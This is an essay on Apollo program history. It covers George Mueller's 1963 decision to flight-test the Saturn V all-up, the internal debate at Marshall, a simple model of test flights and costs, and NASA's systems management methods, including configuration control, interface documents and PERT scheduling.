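# All-up testing and systems management in Apollo, and whether management choices set the date of the moon landing

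## The moon landing schedule in September 1963

Apollo was the United States program that put twelve astronauts on the moon between July 1969 and December 1972. President John F. Kennedy set its goal and deadline in a speech to Congress on 25 May 1961, when he asked the country to commit itself to landing a man on the moon and bringing him back safely "before this decade is out". NASA, the civilian space agency, ran the program, and private contractors built most of the hardware. Neil Armstrong stepped onto the moon on 20 July 1969, a little over eight years after the speech and about five months before the deadline.

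Historians and engineers still disagree about what set the date of the moon landing. Some credit NASA's managers, especially for two changes George Mueller made in late 1963, just after he took charge of manned space flight. He dropped the plan to flight-test the moon rocket one stage at a time and decided to fly it complete on its first launch, a practice called all-up testing. He also brought in systems management, the Air Force's methods for coordinating the many organizations that build one large system. Others think the landing came when the engines, stages and spacecraft were ready, and could not have come much sooner under any managers. Others point to money and the political wish to beat the Soviet Union. All of these explanations have to account for the poor state of the schedule Mueller inherited.

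### What NASA had to build

NASA took almost eighteen months from Kennedy's speech to settle how it would get to the moon at all. Its early plans assumed a huge rocket, Nova, that would send one large spacecraft straight to the lunar surface. The space historian John Logsdon, in *Project Apollo*, traces how the agency came round instead to lunar orbit rendezvous, which it announced as final in November 1962. A single smaller rocket would send two spacecraft to the moon together. Only the lighter one would land, and it would then climb back to meet the other in lunar orbit. That choice settled the list of hardware:

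- The Saturn V, the moon rocket, stood 363 feet tall with its spacecraft on top. It had three stages, each a separate section with its own tanks and engines that drops away once it has done its work. The first stage (S-IC) burned kerosene and liquid oxygen in five F-1 engines of 1.5 million pounds of thrust each. The second (S-II) and third (S-IVB) burned liquid hydrogen, a much more temperamental fuel, in a smaller engine, the J-2. The third stage also had to shut down in earth orbit and restart to send the astronauts on to the moon.
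- The Saturn I and Saturn IB were smaller rockets for work in earth orbit. The eight first-stage engines of the Saturn I together produced about as much thrust as one F-1. The Saturn IB was an upgraded version, with the S-IVB as its upper stage.
- The command and service module carried three astronauts to lunar orbit and home again. The crew lived in the command module, and the service module held the main engine and supplies. North American Aviation built it, and also built the Saturn V's second stage.
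- The lunar module, from Grumman, took two of the three down to the surface and back up.
- Launch Complex 39, on Merritt Island next to Cape Canaveral in Florida, had a building tall enough to assemble the rocket upright and two launch pads.

Work on the items began at different times. The Saturn I and the F-1 engine were in development before Kennedy proposed the moon landing, while NASA chose Grumman to build the lunar module only in November 1962.

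### The test plan that Mueller inherited

Engineers do most of their rocket testing on the ground, where they can fire an engine or a whole stage on a stand, look at what broke and fire it again. A flight test is a launch whose main purpose is to find out whether the vehicle works. It covers what a stand cannot reproduce, such as a spent stage falling away and the next one igniting. Flight tests are also expensive. An airplane can fly hundreds or thousands of hours before it enters service, but each Saturn flew only once, and the engineers had only the radioed measurements to learn from.

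The cautious way to flight-test a multistage rocket was to add one untested part at a time. The team first launched a live lower stage under dummy stages, which were inert shells with roughly the size and weight of the real ones, and replaced the dummies with live stages on later flights. If the rocket failed, the fault most likely lay in the new part, and a failure on an early flight did not destroy a costly upper stage.

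D. Brainerd Holmes, who ran manned space flight before Mueller, had built the schedule on this practice. His plan had the first Saturn V flying in March 1966 with only its first stage live. The second, in July 1966, would have live first and second stages and an inert third, so a complete rocket could fly no earlier than the third launch. The plan introduced new guidance in steps too. The Saturn IB would make its first two flights, in August and late 1965, with both stages live but with the older Saturn I's guidance system, and would get its own new electronics in January 1966. The Saturn IB used the S-IVB as its upper stage, so that stage would have flown before the first Saturn V launch, and the S-II would be the only Saturn V upper stage with no flight history.

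Wernher von Braun's team at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Huntsville, Alabama, which was responsible for the Saturns, had good reasons to like this method. Many of its senior people had worked on the V-2 missile in wartime Germany and had fired dozens of test rounds before it went into service. They then had a run of failed launches early in their work on the Redstone and Jupiter missiles for the US Army. Stepwise testing also seemed to work for the Saturn I. By September 1963 the team had launched it four times, each time with a live first stage under dummy upper stages, and all four flights had succeeded. Contractors had planned around the method too. According to *Chariots for Apollo*, NASA's history of the Apollo spacecraft, stepwise testing was the norm when the agency let the main contracts in 1961 and 1962, and NASA bought hardware and built facilities to suit it.

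Before a rocket could carry a crew, NASA had to man-rate it, which meant showing by test and analysis that it was safe enough. In September 1963 the schedule called for man-rating three rockets, the Saturn I, the IB and the V, with four manned flights on the Saturn I alone. *What If Apollo Astronauts Could Not Ride the Saturn V Rocket?* (2015), by the space historian David Portree, describes a contingency plan that two RAND Corporation engineers, E. Harris and J. Brom, wrote in May 1965. They supposed that the Saturn V worked but that NASA could not certify it for astronauts. NASA would then launch the Saturn V without a crew and send the astronauts up before or after it on a Saturn IB, and they would change ships in earth orbit. The only new equipment was a special docking unit, which Harris and Brom thought would take about a year and cost perhaps several million dollars. NASA never took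 up the idea, but by their reckoning the program could have done without man-rating the Saturn V if necessary.

### Which delays mattered

Flight tests were one of many chains of work. Planners call the longest chain of dependent tasks in a project the critical path. Shortening this path by a month moves the end date up by a month, as long as it remains the longest, but finishing other work sooner doesn't change the end date.

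A memo from January 1963 shows how this looked for Apollo. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, sent the president two versions of the schedule, one on the existing budget and one with a further $326.7 million. NASA's *Exploring the Unknown*, a collection of the program's documents, reprints the dates:

| Milestone | Existing budget | With $326.7 million more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spacecraft at the Cape for first manned flight | November 1964 | September 1964 |
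| First manned flight, on a Saturn I | February 1965 | December 1964 |
| First Saturn IB launch | August 1965 | April 1965 |
| First Saturn V launch | March 1966 | October 1965 |
| First landing attempt | October 1967 | May 1967 |

The extra money would bring the spacecraft forward by two months and both the Saturn V and the landing by five. Wiesner concluded that the landing could come sooner only if the Saturn V did, so he recommended spending only the $103.8 million that would go to the rocket. He cautioned that an earlier Saturn V did not guarantee an earlier landing, since the spacecraft might be late, but time lost on the rocket could never be made up. In critical-path terms, he thought the Saturn V was then on the longest chain of tasks but was not sure it would stay there.

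### The Disher–Tischler estimate

Holmes resigned in June 1963, after a dispute with NASA's administrator, James Webb, over extra money for Apollo. Mueller arrived at the start of September from Space Technology Laboratories, a contractor where he had worked on the Air Force's Minuteman missile. He almost immediately asked two veteran headquarters engineers, John Disher and Adelbert Tischler, for an independent estimate of when Apollo would land. He gave them two weeks, and they briefed him on 28 September.

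They set out to find the earliest date for a first landing attempt that they could give with about 50 percent confidence, and then to work out what it would take to reach 90 percent. The ground rules matter as much as the answer:

- NASA would make no basic change in technical concept or approach.
- Spending on research and development, including advanced projects, would not rise above $3 billion a year from fiscal 1966.
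- Staff numbers would stay at the fiscal 1965 level.
- Apollo would keep its "DX" rating, the top government priority, which gave it first call on scarce resources other than money.
- Each flight mission would need two scheduled flights, and no more than four manned flights could take place in a year.

Under those rules, Disher and Tischler put the first landing attempt at about late 1971. They concluded that NASA was unlikely to land within the decade at acceptable risk, and that the cost through the first attempt would be roughly $24 billion. They also called it unrealistic to expect a landing attempt on one of the early manned Saturn V flights, because they thought technical problems were probable. Their findings pointed strongly toward cancelling the manned Saturn I flights. Portree gives the same briefing date and landing estimate.

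Disher and Tischler were looking for a date with about even odds, so late 1971 is best read as a middle estimate. It assumed a particular plan and budget. They thought that another $400 million to $700 million in fiscal 1965, and $700 million to $1.1 billion in each of the next two years, could bring the landing forward by one to two years and lower the total cost. That extra $1.8 billion to $2.9 billion would have moved the first attempt to between late 1969 and late 1970, so only the optimistic end of their range met Kennedy's deadline.

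The best-known figure from the review is the one-in-ten chance of landing by 1970 that, according to *Chariots for Apollo*, Disher and Tischler gave. It is plausible next to even odds for late 1971, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the late-1971 date. It appears neither in the excerpts of the briefing in *Exploring the Unknown* nor in Portree's article. *Getting to the moon on time*, a University of North Dakota profile of Disher, repeats the figure but takes it from *Chariots for Apollo*. That book's note cites the briefing together with interviews that Disher gave in 1967 and Tischler in 1972, so one of them may have recalled the figure years later.

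Mueller took the two engineers to repeat the briefing for Robert Seamans, NASA's associate administrator, who according to Logsdon found it "unsatisfactory". According to a handwritten note by NASA's historian Eugene Emme, dated August 1976, Seamans asked for all copies to be "withdrawn". In some later accounts he ordered them destroyed, and the North Dakota profile gives that version as fact. Neither *Chariots for Apollo* nor Portree mentions any order. A request to withdraw the copies seems likely enough, since the findings contradicted the official schedule, but the source is a note written thirteen years later, and at least one copy survived in NASA's history office.

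### Three dates for one landing

Within about five weeks Mueller had told the three manned space flight centers to fly the complete Saturn V from its first launch. The landing then came more than two years ahead of the Disher–Tischler date. His decision may not explain the whole difference, because by the briefing's estimates extra money alone could recover one to two years. In a 1964 interview with NBC, after the change of test plan, Disher predicted a landing around the middle of 1969. This is suggestive but weak evidence that the change brought the landing forward, because he was a NASA official speaking in public and could hardly have named a date outside the decade.

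Against the older schedule, from January 1963, the landing was 21 months late. Almost all of that delay had built up before the first Saturn V flew on 9 November 1967, 20 months behind its planned date. From first launch to landing, the plan allowed 19 months and NASA took 20. The two intervals are not alike, since the plan began with a mostly inert rocket and the actual flights began with a complete vehicle, but they suggest that most of the delay came while contractors and NASA were getting the hardware ready on the ground. In February 1961, before Kennedy had committed to a landing, a NASA working group under George Low concluded that one needed no invention or breakthrough and could happen between 1968 and 1971. Both the actual landing and the Disher–Tischler estimate fall within that range, though Low's group was working from early paper studies and put the cost at only $7 billion, so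 its dates may owe something to luck.

Some of the eight years therefore went into work that no manager could have skipped, and some depended on decisions about testing, organization and budgets that could have been different. The three accounts of Apollo disagree about how many years belong in each group.

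## The all-up decision and how the method works

Mueller changed the test plan in a short memo dated 31 October 1963 and sent by teletype the next day. He addressed it to the directors of the three manned space flight centers: Marshall, the Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston, and the launch center at the Cape. He had prepared them at a meeting on 29 October, where he asked for more flights of complete vehicles and fewer "dead-end" tests, meaning tests of parts that would need major changes before they could fly a real mission. He also wanted contractors to ship complete hardware to the Cape, so that launch crews would have as little rebuilding to do as possible.

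### The memo and its schedule

In *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule*, Mueller (1963) cancelled the crewed Saturn I flights. He wrote that the first Saturn IB (SA-201) and the first Saturn V (SA-501) should fly with all stages live and carry complete spacecraft for their missions. The first two Saturn Vs would send the command module back into the atmosphere at the speed of a return from the moon.

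The meaning of "complete" depended on the mission. A reentry test needed only the command and service module, and the first Saturn V carried a dummy lunar module in 1967 because the real one was late, as Portree notes in *What If Apollo Astronauts Could Not Ride the Saturn V Rocket?*.

Mueller told planners to assume two successful flights of each rocket before one carried astronauts, so the third of each type could have a crew. The official schedule, however, would show the first crew on the seventh, with the flights in between listed as man-rating flights. These are the main dates:

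| Flight | Role | Rocket due at the Cape | Spacecraft due at the Cape | Official launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SA-201 | First Saturn IB, all stages live | August 1965 | June 1965 | January 1966 |
| SA-203 | Earliest possible crew on a Saturn IB | February 1966 | December 1965 | July 1966 |
| SA-207 | First official crew on a Saturn IB | November 1966 | September 1966 | April 1967 |
| SA-501 | First Saturn V, all-up, reentry test | June 1966 | May 1966 | January 1967 |
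| SA-502 | Second reentry test | October 1966 | August 1966 | April 1967 |
| SA-503 | Earliest possible crew on a Saturn V | January 1967 | November 1966 | July 1967 |
| SA-507 | First official crew on a Saturn V | October 1967 | August 1967 | April 1968 |
| SA-515 | Last Saturn V listed | February 1969 | December 1968 | August 1969 |

Mueller wanted dates that NASA had a good chance of meeting or beating, and he built slack into the schedule. Contractors had to deliver each Saturn V six or seven months before its official launch date, so it could fly several months early. On both rockets, the earliest possible crewed flight was nine months before the official one.

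The first Saturn V launch also moved later, from March 1966 under Holmes's plan to January 1967 under Mueller's. But Holmes would not have flown a complete rocket until his third launch, which at his four-month spacing meant about November 1966 at the earliest. Mueller's plan removed the two earlier flights of partial rockets, along with the work of preparing and analyzing them, but on paper it didn't bring the first complete Saturn V forward.

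The launch team at the Cape had tentatively planned to start testing Launch Complex 39 in July 1965 with 500-F, a non-flying Saturn V. Mueller's revision moved the start to February 1966, according to *Moonport*, a history of the Apollo launch facilities. General Samuel Phillips, the Apollo program director, kept January 1967 as the date of the first Saturn V launch when he announced a schedule in February 1965, although planners doubted they could meet it. The rocket flew in November 1967, ten months late.

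### The argument at Marshall

Mueller gave the centers until 11 November to comment and wanted an official schedule by 25 November. Von Braun raised the teletype with his senior staff at lunch on Monday, 4 November, and they argued about it for days. Robert Young, who ran the industrial side of the center, remembered the reaction as shock and disbelief. Another participant, Frank Williams, could not recall anyone who thought the idea was good or would work.

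Some objections were specific. The team was not sure that it could make the second stage's cluster of five hydrogen-burning engines work, or that the instrument unit, the ring of guidance electronics above the third stage, would be ready. Walter Haeussermann, who headed the guidance laboratory, pointed out that nobody could predict how likely an all-up launch was to succeed. Nobody could even estimate the chance that a first stage would work on its first flight.

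Marshall was a poor source for such a number. *The Center in the Saturn Years*, by Dunar and Waring, describes a staff that distrusted reliability statistics because these came from mass production and NASA was building only a handful of rockets. In one Marshall story, headquarters asked von Braun how reliable a Saturn stage was, and he answered 0.99999 because he had asked five laboratory directors whether it would cause trouble and each had replied "Nein". The forecasts that people did make were not much better. William Lucas, a Marshall engineer who later became its director, recalled in his foreword to Bilstein's *Stages to Saturn* (1980) that officials had expected half of the ten Saturn I launches to fail, but none did.

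Von Braun and his deputy, Eberhard Rees, came to agree with Mueller. Rees later stressed that each partial rocket would have differed from the last, so crews would have had to reconfigure the launch site before every launch. He thought this would have made a landing within the decade very doubtful.

Von Braun had a reply ready on 8 November. He wrote that he saw no fundamental reason not to fly all-up on the first launch, but he urged NASA to keep a fallback position in case technical, schedule or funding trouble developed before then. He first read the draft to Mueller over the telephone and told him that the Marshall team was solidly behind the idea. This was an exaggeration, and Dieter Grau, the head of the quality laboratory, wrote years later that he knew of no consensus in favor. Grau thought that neither side could prove its case and that von Braun decided Marshall should share the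 risk with Mueller.

The doubters kept arguing against all-up testing. When Mueller and Seamans visited Huntsville in early December, Arthur Rudolph, the Saturn V program manager, showed Seamans a model of the Saturn V beside a Minuteman model on the same scale. Mueller's team had planned the Minuteman's flight tests on the all-up principle, but the Minuteman was a much smaller, solid-fuel missile with none of the Saturn's pumps, valves and supercold tanks. Seamans said he saw the point. Rudolph then made the same comparison to Mueller, who answered, "So what?"

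Mueller remembered Seamans as an ally. In an interview with Klesius (2011) in *A&S Interview*, he said that von Braun's people met with Seamans in late 1963 and tried to persuade him that the plan was foolish, but Seamans sent them back to talk to Mueller. This could be the same visit. Either way, Seamans did not overrule Mueller. Mueller also told the Johnson Space Center Oral History Project (1998) that Kurt Debus, who ran the launch center at the Cape, backed the idea as soon as he had thought about it, because Debus had seen rockets blow up at every stage of flight.

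Von Braun's own account, in *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, seems partly mistaken. He dated the episode to 1964 and remembered Mueller mentioning all-up testing casually on a visit, but he had answered Mueller's teletype in writing in November 1963. He also recalled a plan for at least ten uncrewed Saturn V flights, with the landing perhaps on the seventeenth launch. That is hard to reconcile with the January 1963 schedule, which left only 19 months between the first Saturn V launch and the first landing attempt, so seventeen launches would have meant almost one a month. He may have been recalling how many flights his colleagues wanted.

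*Building Saturn*, a NASA history, calls this clash over testing the biggest problem with the Saturn V, bigger than the hardware problems. I doubt the evidence supports that ranking.

Marshall accepted the plan on paper within eight days of the teletype, but weld flaws in the second stage were still delaying the first launch in June 1967.

### What the ground tests had to catch

Mueller's plan depended on finding most faults before launch, and Marshall's caution helped him do so. Karl Heimburg, who ran Marshall's test laboratory, argued in 1961 that every sensitive part, subassembly and stage needed its own tests, on full-scale flight equipment and in conditions harsher than flight. He warned that money saved on ground tests would be spent on failed missions and repeated tests. According to Dunar and Waring, testing accounted for half of the Saturn project's labor and material costs.

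The tests worked upward from parts to the whole rocket:

- **Parts.** Engineers worked out the vibration, temperature, pressure and other stresses that each part would face, tested it against somewhat worse, and gave it a reliability figure. Von Braun gives 0.9999998 as an example. The product of all the figures had to stay above 0.990 for the whole rocket. If every part were as good as his example, and any single failure would lose the rocket, it could have about 50,000 such parts before it fell below the goal.
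- **Engines.** Each F-1 ran for an average of 650 seconds on a test stand before launch, and for about 150 seconds in flight.
- **Stages.** In 1966 NASA ran a test version of the second stage for 354.5 seconds, its first full-length firing at the Mississippi test site. According to captions in *Saturn Apollo Program*, every second stage that flew went through tests there as well.
- **The whole rocket.** Marshall stood a full Saturn V in a 360-foot tower and shook it to see how it would bend and vibrate in flight. The National Park Service's *Saturn V Dynamic Test Stand* describes this as the last step before the rocket was cleared to fly. The shaking went on for more than 450 hours, by the count in NASA's *Saturn V S IC Stage at Dynamic Test*.
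- **Guidance and control.** Simulators let engineers fly the rocket electronically through a jet stream, or with one second-stage engine out, and watch how the remaining engines swiveled to correct its course.
- **The launch site.** The 500-F let crews practice stacking and checking a Saturn V in 1966. NASA gave it mockup engines and weights in place of real ones.

The full countdown rehearsal for the first Saturn V, in 1967, took three weeks instead of about one. First-stage propellant valves opened all at once rather than in sequence, crews damaged parts of the second stage by filling its oxygen tanks too fast, and moisture shorted cable connections on the third. These faults caused delays, but they appeared while the rocket was still on the pad.

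### Counting the flights

A simple model shows what all-up testing saves. Suppose a rocket has *n* stages, and *D* of them have one hidden defect each. A defect appears when its stage first fires in flight, and it ends that flight, so the stages above it go untested. Engineers then find and fix the defect.

Stage-by-stage testing needs a successful flight with one live stage, another with two, and so on up to *n*. Each defect adds one failed flight, which makes *n* + *D* flights. All-up testing needs only one successful flight of the complete rocket, plus the same *D* failures, or 1 + *D* flights. The saving is

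(*n* + *D*) − (1 + *D*) = *n* − 1.

*D* drops out. Haeussermann was right that nobody knew the odds of failure, but the number of flights saved does not depend on them.

Suppose only the second of the Saturn V's three stages had a defect. Under stage-by-stage testing, the first launch would succeed, the second would fail when the second stage ignited, the third would repeat the test with the fault fixed, and the fourth would fly the complete rocket. Under all-up testing, the first launch would fail at the same point and the second would succeed, so the tests would take two flights instead of four. The third stage would also get its first test on the second launch instead of the fourth.

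Mueller made the same point less formally to the oral history project, saying that a vehicle likely to be lost could be lost at any stage, so NASA might as well go as far as it could and find out where the problems were. He also told Klesius that stage-by-stage testing meant designing a new vehicle for each added stage. Von Braun came to accept a version of this argument. Water is far denser than liquid hydrogen, so a rocket with water-filled dummy stages would be much shorter than the real one and would fly and bend differently. Engineers could avoid this by filling full-size dummies with hydrogen, but then they might as well burn it and test a live stage.

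The odds do affect how much hardware is used up. The first Saturn V cost an estimated $135 million, and its spacecraft another $45 million. Suppose, as a rough simplification, that the three stages cost $45 million each and the dummies cost nothing. Suppose also that stage-by-stage flights carry a real spacecraft only when all three stages are live. Since nothing comes back for reuse, successful flights consume hardware too:

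| Stages with a defect | Flights, stage by stage | Flights, all-up | Hardware cost, stage by stage | Hardware cost, all-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 | 1 | $315 million | $180 million |
| First only | 4 | 2 | $360 million | $360 million |
| Second only | 4 | 2 | $405 million | $360 million |
| Third only | 4 | 2 | $495 million | $360 million |
| First and second | 5 | 3 | $450 million | $540 million |
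| All three | 6 | 4 | $630 million | $720 million |

All-up testing saves two flights in every row, but it can waste more hardware when the lower stages are bad, because each failure also destroys good upper stages and a spacecraft. If every stage has the same independent chance of a defect, the two plans have equal average costs when that chance is 60 percent, and all-up testing is cheaper below that. Even at 50 percent, about as pessimistic as the early Saturn I forecasts, all-up testing averages $450 million and stage-by-stage testing roughly $473 million, although the first all-up launch would have only a one-in-eight chance of working. Unequal stage prices would shift these figures. The figures also leave out the cost of running the pads and the workforce, which would favor all-up testing because it needs fewer flights.

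### Where the count breaks down

In the model, a failed launch destroys one vehicle, but a rocket that explodes near the ground can also destroy the pad. Lucas watched his first Redstone rise about thirty feet, fall back and explode, and a Saturn V was much larger. Workers were still finishing the second of Launch Complex 39's pads in 1967. Stage-by-stage testing would not have removed this danger, since the huge first stage had to be live on the first launch under either plan. But live upper stages would add hydrogen and oxygen to the explosion, while dummy stages would contain only water. Rebuilding a pad could easily take more months than flying two fewer tests would save.

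The other weak point is that engineers may not know where to look for the cause of a failure when three new stages and a new spacecraft fly together. Heimburg, in a 1989 interview that NASA published in 2016, said the worst thing that could happen was for something to go wrong without anyone knowing what it was. He pushed hard to get instrumentation to prevent this, and the first Saturn V returned about 2,860 measurements.

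The second Saturn V flight, on 4 April 1968, tested this approach. The first stage developed pogo, a lengthwise vibration that NASA notes had also occurred in earlier rockets. Two second-stage engines shut down early, and the third stage failed to restart. Temperature readings led investigators to a leak in the fuel line to one second-stage engine's igniter. The line had broken and the engine shut down, then a misdirected signal closed a valve on a working engine next to it. Data from the third stage pointed to the same kind of broken line.

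Engineers could not at first explain why the lines broke. In tests in ordinary air, the lines survived pressures, flow rates and vibration greater than any expected in flight. Engineers then tested eight of them in a vacuum chamber, and all eight broke within 100 seconds. In the earlier tests, the supercold lines had liquefied the air around them, and the liquid had damped the vibration. A stage-by-stage program might have revealed the fault on an earlier flight of the second stage, with fewer possible causes to investigate, but the all-up flight exposed problems in all three stages at once. In the model, exposing those problems would have taken three failed launches.

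The model also assumes that the first flight always reveals a defect, but the pogo on the first Saturn V was too weak to cause alarm. Extra flights of the first stage would have given engineers more chances to notice it, which is an advantage of the older method. Mueller's rule of two successful flights before a crewed one offered some protection, but NASA did not strictly follow it. The third Saturn V carried astronauts around the moon in December 1968, after one clean flight and one with three engine failures. NASA relied on static firings of the repaired stages in August and a review of every anomaly from both launches instead of a second clean flight.

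## Systems management: how Apollo controlled changes, interfaces and schedules

NASA reorganized itself on 1 November 1963, the same day that Mueller's all-up memo went out by teletype. Until then, program directors in Washington had told each center director what to build, while Seamans supervised the running of his center. The reorganization gave both jobs to three associate administrators, each with a group of programs and the field centers that did most of the work on them. Mueller got the three manned space flight centers, with policy direction over their directors as well as the Apollo program director. Before the reorganization, Holmes could give von Braun orders about Apollo work but had no authority over the general running of Marshall.

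### The matching offices

Mueller also wanted to know what was going on. He thought the centers were too independent and did not talk to headquarters regularly enough. His remedy was to have a program office in Washington and one at each center, all with the same five staff offices. Bilstein (1974), in *The Saturn Management Concept*, lists their duties at Marshall:

- Program control handled budgets, schedules, contracts, logistics and configuration management.
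- Systems engineering wrote the mission description and the overall specifications.
- Test planned and coordinated the tests and set the requirements for checking out the hardware.
- Reliability and quality set standards, compiled statistics and collected failure reports.
- Flight operations made sure that the hardware was ready for a manned flight.

Formal orders still went from Mueller to the center director and then to the program manager, but day to day a scheduler in Huntsville could call the scheduler who did the same job in Washington. People at NASA called these offices "GEM boxes", after Mueller's initials. Rudolph insisted that the people who ran them in his Saturn V office ranked equally with the managers of the individual stages.

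Marshall had run the Saturns differently. Its Saturn Systems Office had only 154 people in the spring of 1963, while each of the nine technical divisions, called laboratories, had several hundred. Von Braun and the laboratory chiefs made most technical decisions by consensus. This worked well enough while Marshall built the Saturn I's lower stage in its own shops, but the Saturn V came from contractors all over the country. Marshall therefore gave equal standing to the laboratories and a new Industrial Operations division, which had program offices for the Saturn I and IB, the Saturn V and the engines. Responsibility for the engines moved out of the laboratories. Marshall made these changes on 1 September 1963, just as Mueller arrived, so its managers had probably planned much of the structure before he could influence it.

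### Phillips and the Air Force officers

Mueller wanted Brigadier General Samuel Phillips to manage Apollo. Phillips had directed the Minuteman program since 1959, so Mueller knew his work. Phillips had hoped to return to the Strategic Air Command, according to Landis in the Air Force history *50 Years After the Eagle Landed*. General Bernard Schriever, who ran Air Force missile development, was reluctant to lose his best manager but thought the Air Force could learn about manned space flight. *The Apollo Spacecraft* (Morse and Bays, 1973) dates Phillips's arrival as deputy program director to December 1963. He became director about nine months later.

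Phillips thought NASA was a very good technical organization with "almost no management capability". Marshall's Eberhard Rees likewise said that NASA had no comprehensive management system when Apollo began. In January 1964 Phillips asked Schriever for more officers. Schriever wanted a detailed request, so Phillips listed 55 positions, mainly in program control and configuration management, and the effort became known as Project 55. The U.S. Space Force's *Gen. Samuel C. Phillips* reports that he placed 55 officers in Gemini and Apollo, but Landis gives 55 as the number of positions requested, so the number of officers who came may have been different.

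Some people suspected that the Air Force was trying to take over the civilian space program. In May 1964, Leavitt's *How USAF's Missile Program Helped the Nation off the Pad* dismissed them as people who liked looking for Air Force colonels under the bed. Leavitt's explanation was that NASA needed people who had run very large development programs, and the Air Force had them. This is plausible, although he was writing for an Air Force magazine and was hardly neutral.

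### Configuration management

Phillips's main tool was configuration management, which meant keeping an approved written description of the hardware and allowing changes only through a board that weighed cost, schedule and effects on other parts. The Air Force had set out the method in a series of manuals, and NASA used a simplified version. The need for it grew with the number of organizations. An engineer at Marshall could walk down the hall to ask who else depended on a valve, but one at a contractor might not know whom to ask. In *The Secret of Apollo*, a history of systems management, Johnson argues that paying more to ensure success cost less than failure.

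Phillips issued NASA's *Apollo configuration management manual* (NPC 500-1) on 18 May 1964. Each center had to set up a control board, and headquarters told contractors how to write specifications and propose changes. According to *Moonport*, Phillips patterned the manual on Air Force procedures. The foreword, as quoted in RR Auction's listing for a surviving copy, explains that NASA needed exact specifications to draw up realistic schedules, set budgets and negotiate contracts.

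NASA's revised *Apollo Configuration Management Manual* (1970) describes the finished system. The main steps were to write down what NASA had approved, control changes to it, and record when each change went into the hardware. By 1970 NASA had cut the instructions to what it considered the minimum and added rules for computer programs, so the 1964 procedures probably differed in detail.

The approved description was called a baseline. Apollo used three, covering the requirements for the whole program, the design requirements for each item, and the item as built. NASA set them on different dates because some stages and modules were much further along than others. An item was usually the largest assembly that a contractor built in its plant, such as a rocket stage. Contractors tracked the smaller parts and had their own control boards. MIT, which designed the Apollo guidance system, wrote a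 procedure for its board.

NASA also had to control the interfaces, the places where one organization's hardware met another's. The two sides might have to agree on bolt holes, electrical signals or the order of steps in a countdown. They recorded what they agreed in an interface control document (ICD), which neither could change alone. A "level A" document covered an interface between two centers, such as where Houston's command module met the service structure at the Cape. A "level B" document covered an interface within one center's responsibilities, such as the joint between the third stage and the instrument unit above it. Panels of specialists from the centers and contractors worked out the agreements between centers. Under NASA's *Apollo Inter-Center ICD Management Procedure*, each inter-center document showed the numbers of the board directives that had approved it, and a central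 repository sent out copies.

### One change from request to record

This example is invented, but it follows NASA's procedure. Suppose a bracket holding a propellant pipe on the outside of the lunar module cracks in a vibration test. Grumman designs a stronger bracket that weighs two pounds more and sticks out half an inch farther.

1. Grumman checks the baseline. The drawings that NASA approved at the design review show the lighter bracket, so Grumman cannot simply fit the new one. A correction to a drawing note might be a minor change that the contractor could make under its own controls, but this one affects weight and clearance.
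2. Grumman looks at the interface documents. The lunar module rides into space inside an adapter that North American builds, and the new bracket reduces the gap between them. Both contractors work for Houston, so this is a level B interface. North American checks its drawings and finds that the gap is still safe, provided that the two companies revise the document.
3. Grumman's own control board reviews the idea, and the company sends Houston an engineering change proposal. Grumman estimates a cost of $60,000 and three weeks of work, and says that a handling fixture will need altering.
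4. Houston's board weighs the proposal. It looks at the engineering, the interfaces, spare parts, the schedule, the cost and the contract. NASA's rule was to approve changes only when they corrected a safety hazard or were needed to meet an approved requirement, though large savings also got serious attention. A leaking propellant pipe easily qualifies. If the new bracket were only a little easier to make, the board would probably turn it down.
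5. The board approves the change and issues a directive. It covers new production, modules that Grumman has already built, spares, tools, manuals and drawings. The contracting officer then changes the contract, which gives Grumman the authority to do the work.
6. Houston updates its record with the change, the date planned for each lunar module and, later, the date Grumman actually fitted the bracket. The description of any module is now its original baseline plus every approved change fitted since then.

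If a pipe leaked in flight, engineers could look up which bracket was on that module and trace it back through manufacture. Someone at Houston would know to ask why if a planned date passed with no actual date beside it.

Even a two-pound bracket was worth the board's review because small additions add up. If fifty engineers each made a reasonable two-pound addition, the lunar module would be a hundred pounds heavier. Something like this happened to the Saturn V. According to Bilstein, the spacecraft grew heavier, NASA ordered weight savings on the second stage to compensate, and these made the stage harder to build.

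A change went higher when it affected more organizations:

| What the change affected | Who decided |
| --- | --- |
| One stage, with no effect on its neighbors | Project-level board at the center |
| Another contractor's hardware at the same center | Program-level board at the center |
| Another center's hardware | A panel from the centers, working with their boards |
| The launch date, major milestones, the number of vehicles or the program specification | Headquarters board under the Apollo program director |

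The Apollo program director also chaired the Panel Review Board, which settled disagreements between the centers. NASA describes six levels of control in the 1970 manual. It aimed to settle each change at the lowest level where managers could see the effects.

Software did not fit the system quite as well. NASA warned in 1970 that a computer program could go through a very large number of changes, partly because designers deliberately met new needs by changing software instead of hardware. Inspectors could also tell much less about quality from a deck of punched cards than from a bracket.

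### PERT and the critical path

Change boards could judge how a change would affect the schedule only if someone knew how the tasks depended on one another. The Program Evaluation and Review Technique (PERT), which the US Navy developed in the late 1950s for the Polaris missile, mapped these dependencies. NASA's *ASK Bookshelf* credits Phillips with bringing PERT into NASA from the Air Force, but NASA and the Defense Department had already published a joint guide to PERT cost methods in 1962, so he probably extended its use rather than introduced it.

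Here is an invented network with five tasks for getting one rocket stage ready to launch:

| Task | Must follow | Months | Earliest start | Slack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A. Build the stage | Nothing | 10 | Month 0 | 0 |
| B. Build the test stand | Nothing | 7 | Month 0 | 3 |
| C. Test-fire the stage | A and B | 3 | Month 10 | 0 |
| D. Build equipment at the launch site | Nothing | 9 | Month 0 | 4 |
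| E. Assemble and check out the rocket | C and D | 4 | Month 13 | 0 |

Of the three chains, A–C–E takes 17 months, B–C–E takes 14 and D–E takes 13. A–C–E is the longest, so it is the critical path, and the rocket is ready in month 17. Slack is how long a task can be delayed without moving this date. The rocket would be ready no sooner if the program paid to finish the launch-site equipment two months early. If the stage were built five months faster, the rocket would be ready only three months sooner, because the chain that includes the test stand would then be the longest.

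Planners using PERT usually asked for three guesses at each task: an optimistic time *a*, a most likely time *m* and a pessimistic time *b*. The expected time was

(*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6.

If the stage would take 8 months at best, 9 most likely and 16 at worst, the formula gives (8 + 36 + 16) / 6 = 10 months, the figure in the table. The pessimistic case raises the estimate above the most likely time.

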